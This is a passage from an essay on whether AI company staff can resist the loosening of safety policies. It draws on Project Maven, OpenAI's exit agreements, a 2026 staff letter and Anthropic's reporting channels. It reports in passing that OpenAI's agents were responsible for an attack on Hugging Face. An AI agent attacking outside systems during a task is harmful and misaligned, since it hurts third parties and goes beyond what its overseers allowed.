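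Staff can also refuse to work on a project, report a breach or resign, and a developer can't quickly replace people who know how to build its models. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just dismissed. He returned within five days. Hardly any group of customers could threaten a company so seriously, though a change to a clause about safety tests is unlikely to unite nine-tenths of a workforce.

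### What a delay does to staff

Ordinary turnover would remove few employees during a notice period. If 15 per cent of employees leave each year, about 4 per cent leave within 90 days. Hiring matters more at a fast-growing company, because new employees may know of the old policy only from colleagues. If the workforce also doubles each year, people employed on the day of the announcement make up about 81 per cent of staff after 90 days and 43 per cent after a year. These rates are only illustrations.

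Which employees leave may matter more than how many. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that the people who care most about an organisation's decline are often the first to go, so it loses its most active critics. A resignation on day 10 of a notice period may get a news story, but it leaves one fewer objector inside the company on day 30.

Shares give staff a financial reason to stay and keep quiet. *AI's Economic Reckoning* (Guggenheim, July 2026) described many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon-to-be billionaires and decamillionaires. Anthropic listed its shares in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Employees who resign usually give up shares they haven't yet earned, and companies often bar staff from selling for some months after a listing. If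 a company announced a weaker safety policy in those months, many employees would learn of it when leaving could cost them the most.

Selling some shares could make staff bolder, since they would no longer need the salary. A few people will accept a financial loss. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that AI could kill everyone, has pledged to donate his equity, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*. Owning shares can also make staff protest more strongly. When OpenAI's employees demanded Altman's return, they were waiting to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and his dismissal had put the sale in doubt.

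Some employees will get used to the change after a month of planning work around it, and colleagues can explain the reasons for it in far more detail than the company would publish. Outsiders can't tell whether these employees were persuaded or just got used to the change. Many may have been persuaded, as GovAI's analysts were when they came to view Anthropic's version 3.0 more favorably after studying it.

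There is little research on how long employees keep objecting to a company's policy. Labour economists have measured the length of strikes, but most strikes are about pay and end when the two sides settle. Objections to a policy have no such end point, so the best evidence comes from individual disputes.

### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 Google began work on Project Maven, a US Department of Defense programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. The contract became widely known in early March 2018. By early April more than 3,000 employees had signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build technology for warfare. The letter later reached about 4,000 signatures, and by mid-May about a dozen employees had resigned over the project.

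On 1 June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract after it expired in 2019. A week later it published AI principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The employees had discovered work already under way and had no effective date to aim for, yet their pressure grew for almost three months. If Google had given 30 days' notice of the contract in early March, the notice would have ended just as the first few thousand employees were signing the letter, before the resignations became news. A 90-day period would have covered nearly the whole campaign.

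Google carried out the existing contract, so the staff won only a promise about future work. The company withdrew that promise in February 2025 by removing the passage on weapons from its principles. Because Google was loosening a policy it had written for itself, this change is closer to a weakened safety framework than the contract was. It doesn't seem to have set off a staff protest on the scale of the one in 2018, even though the new text allowed more than Project Maven had involved.

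Nearly seven years had passed, and some leaders of the earlier protests had left the company. Meredith Whittaker, one of the best known, left in 2019 after saying that Google had retaliated against her for organising, which the company denied. The industry's attitudes to military work had also changed. Employees can evidently keep objecting for three months, but the Google case gives no reason to expect them to defend the same promise years later.

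Some Google staff organised again in early 2026, after Anthropic had rejected the Department of War's terms for using its models and while Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating to accept them. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, the signers urged their employers to keep limits on military AI. They believed that officials were playing the companies off against each other, and that this worked only while none knew the others' positions. Similarly, an employee who dislikes a new policy can't tell how many of her colleagues agree with her. A notice period would give her time to find out.

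### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them for life from criticising the company and forbade them to mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign. Vox reported the terms on 17 May. Altman said the next day that he was embarrassed, and within a week OpenAI told former staff that it would not take their shares and that most of them were free to speak.

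On 4 June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking AI companies for protection against retaliation. The South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reported their complaint that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns outside their companies. All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously. The signers also asked for a way to report risks anonymously to boards, regulators and independent experts, but they got no comparably quick result on that request.

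News coverage set off this dispute too, and the staff had no deadline for winning it. The company gave way within days, about as fast as WhatsApp postponed its terms, probably because OpenAI's terms were hard to defend in public and easy to drop. But the agreements had been in use for years before anyone outside the company could object. A company's staff may be silent because of a contract they aren't allowed to mention.

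### Pacing the Frontier

*Pacing the Frontier*, the largest staff letter about AI safety, appeared on 28 July 2026. It warned that AI companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control them. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to slow development deliberately.

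The letter is about the pace of development across the industry. It doesn't object to any loosened policy or ask any company to slow down. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some people outside OpenAI thought the July attack on Hugging Face had crossed the Critical threshold in the company's Preparedness Framework, at which OpenAI had pledged to pause. Hundreds of staff signed the letter about AI risk in the same week as this dispute over whether OpenAI had kept its own policy, but the letter doesn't mention it.

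The letter's request for a government programme was also easy for company leaders to support. Dario Amodei and several of Anthropic's other co-founders signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI endorsed the aim and said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Employees who object to weakening a safety policy would be opposing the executives who proposed the change, so a letter against it would probably attract far fewer signatures.

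Even though their own leaders had signed the letter, almost a quarter of the signers withheld their names. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories at launch, and a copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved the same day shows 867 named and 267 anonymous. Some may have wanted privacy for reasons unrelated to their employer.

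The number of signatures grew quickly at first, then more slowly. It had passed 1,200 by the afternoon of 29 July, according to Nolan, and Willison (2026) gave it as 1,324 on 2 August. The list gained at least 67 names in about a day, and then fewer than 31 a day for the next four days. This slowdown resembles the early fall in page views after a news event, but it is a poor measure of lasting concern because nobody can sign twice and the organisers had gathered most of the names before the launch.

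The staff seem to have been reacting mainly to the Hugging Face attack. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI disclosed on 21 July, a week before the letter, that its agents were responsible. Concern about automated research was older, and Anthropic had published a warning about it in June, so the attack may have contributed more to the number of signatures than to the idea. The signers set no deadline for the government.

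It is hard to say what the letter achieved beyond OpenAI's endorsement. On 29 September, 63 days after the launch, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* lists the accord's four voluntary commitments, which cover internal controls, a team to oversee them, outside assessment and a board committee. None creates a way to slow development, and none is international. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which could become a first step towards what the letter asked for. But Amodei had called for coordination on the pace of development earlier in September, and the Hugging Face attack had alarmed officials as well as staff, so the letter was at most one of several causes of the accord.

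The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that the signers also disagreed with each other. One of them, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, wanted AI companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Such a group can unite behind a short, general text for a launch, but to campaign against a particular clause, its members would need to agree on what the clause should say.

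### Anthropic's staff and version 3.0

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to keep the risk from its own models acceptable. Its employees had better grounds to object than most outsiders. Oliver Habryka recalled that several had assured people outside the company that the policy was binding. Employees do not appear to have organised any public protest, but this is weak evidence that they agreed with the change, since an internal protest could easily have gone unnoticed.

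Staff may have argued about the change before it was announced. Version 3.0 was a comprehensive rewrite, which takes time to draft, and some employees must have seen it before 24 February. After the announcement, staff who disagreed would have had to publicly criticise a finished decision.

Employees may also have been persuaded. People who had tried to apply the old rules knew how hard it was to show that a model was safe, and some probably found the new version more honest. Coxon resigned more than six months later, and his warning was about AI in general, so it is weak evidence of how staff viewed this policy. With a notice period, an outsider could at least have asked staff for their views while the old rules still applied.

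### What Anthropic's reporting channels cover

Anthropic's policy gives staff two relevant protections. One is a channel for reporting, anonymously if they wish, that the company may not be complying with the policy. In the May 2025 version, Anthropic promised only that staff could notify the Responsible Scaling Officer. In the current version, 3.4, it promises a choice of recipients, including at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer, and a board member if the complaint is about the officer's own conduct. This is an improvement because the officer also proposes changes to the policy.

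Anthropic promises to investigate reports promptly, protect the people who make them from retaliation and update the board on them every quarter. If a report proves correct and involves a material safety risk, the company must tell the board promptly but only "may" tell the public. According to its policy updates page, Anthropic revised its detailed reporting rules internally in February 2026 and posted them on 24 March. The revision added a way to ask informally about possible violations. AIWI, an initiative that supports AI whistleblowers, stresses that the rules are explicitly not a complete whistleblowing policy, since other kinds of misconduct fall under policies that Anthropic had not published.

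A noncompliance channel is of limited use once the company has changed the policy, because staff have to measure compliance against the current text. For example, before Anthropic changed its security policy in May 2025, an employee who thought a sophisticated insider could steal model weights might have reported a breach when the stricter safeguards came into use. Once Anthropic had excluded such insiders, the same worry was no longer a matter of noncompliance. Even in 2024, when *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* introduced the channel, it was for concerns about "our implementation of our RSP".

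A notice period would make the channel more useful, because the old rules would bind the company until the effective date and staff could report any team that started working under the new ones early. Under Anthropic's current rule, there may be no such period.

Staff could also use the channel to object to how Anthropic made a change. For example, the policy requires Anthropic to record the differences in the change log. Zhu found that companies' accounts of their changes often leave out weakened clauses. If Anthropic's log did so, an employee who knew about the omission could arguably report it as a breach. Employees are better placed to notice such omissions than outsiders comparing two long documents. But Anthropic could resolve the complaint by correcting the log and still keep the weaker clause.

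Anthropic also promises not to impose non-disparagement terms on employees, candidates or former employees that could discourage them from publicly raising safety concerns about the company. If it offers an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, the person may still raise safety concerns and disclose that the clause exists. That rules out the kind of secrecy that surrounded OpenAI's exit agreements. The promise also covers more than the noncompliance channel, because an employee can criticise a policy that the company is following fully.

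The promise doesn't lift duties of confidentiality, so a critic may be free to call a new threshold too lax but unable to publish the test results that convinced her. Anthropic can also revise the promise, since it is part of the policy. California's law on advanced AI protects certain safety staff who report to the authorities a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the law, but it may not cover an employee who merely thinks a lawful policy change is unwise.

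### Who can read the full risk reports

Staff need information to judge whether a loosening matters, and Anthropic narrowed access to some of it in July 2026. Until then, it had required itself to share fully unredacted Risk Reports with all regular-clearance employees. Since version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, it has had to share them with at least 200 employees, while other regular-clearance employees receive minimally redacted copies. Anthropic explained that some information may be both material to its risk assessment and so sensitive that fewer people should see it, especially as the company grows.

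The reason is plausible, since each additional reader could leak the report, and a report on dangerous models may contain details that would help attackers. Two hundred people is also far more than the handful of outsiders who read these policies closely. But the minimum doesn't rise as the company grows. For example, 200 would be 5 per cent of 4,000 regular-clearance employees but 2.5 per cent of 8,000. The policy has no rule for choosing the 200, so Anthropic could meet the minimum without including the people most likely to object.

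Anthropic must arrange an external review when a report covers highly capable models and the public version leaves out so much that an outsider couldn't judge its conclusions. The company's leaders or the Trust decide whether a report meets that description. Anthropic points out that many employees will have the unredacted version and can raise concerns if they think it does. After July, fewer people can compare the two versions, and an employee with a redacted copy may not know whether the missing lines would change her mind.

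External reviewers can make up for part of this loss. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the August report and other unpublished data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed low catastrophic risks, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the review, and METR had the right to disclose whether it had.

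METR published its disagreement on 5 November, at least 66 days after the report it was checking. An employee with the full report could have reached the same view in August, within a 30-day notice period. Colleagues with a redacted copy might have had to trust her judgment or wait for METR to publish.
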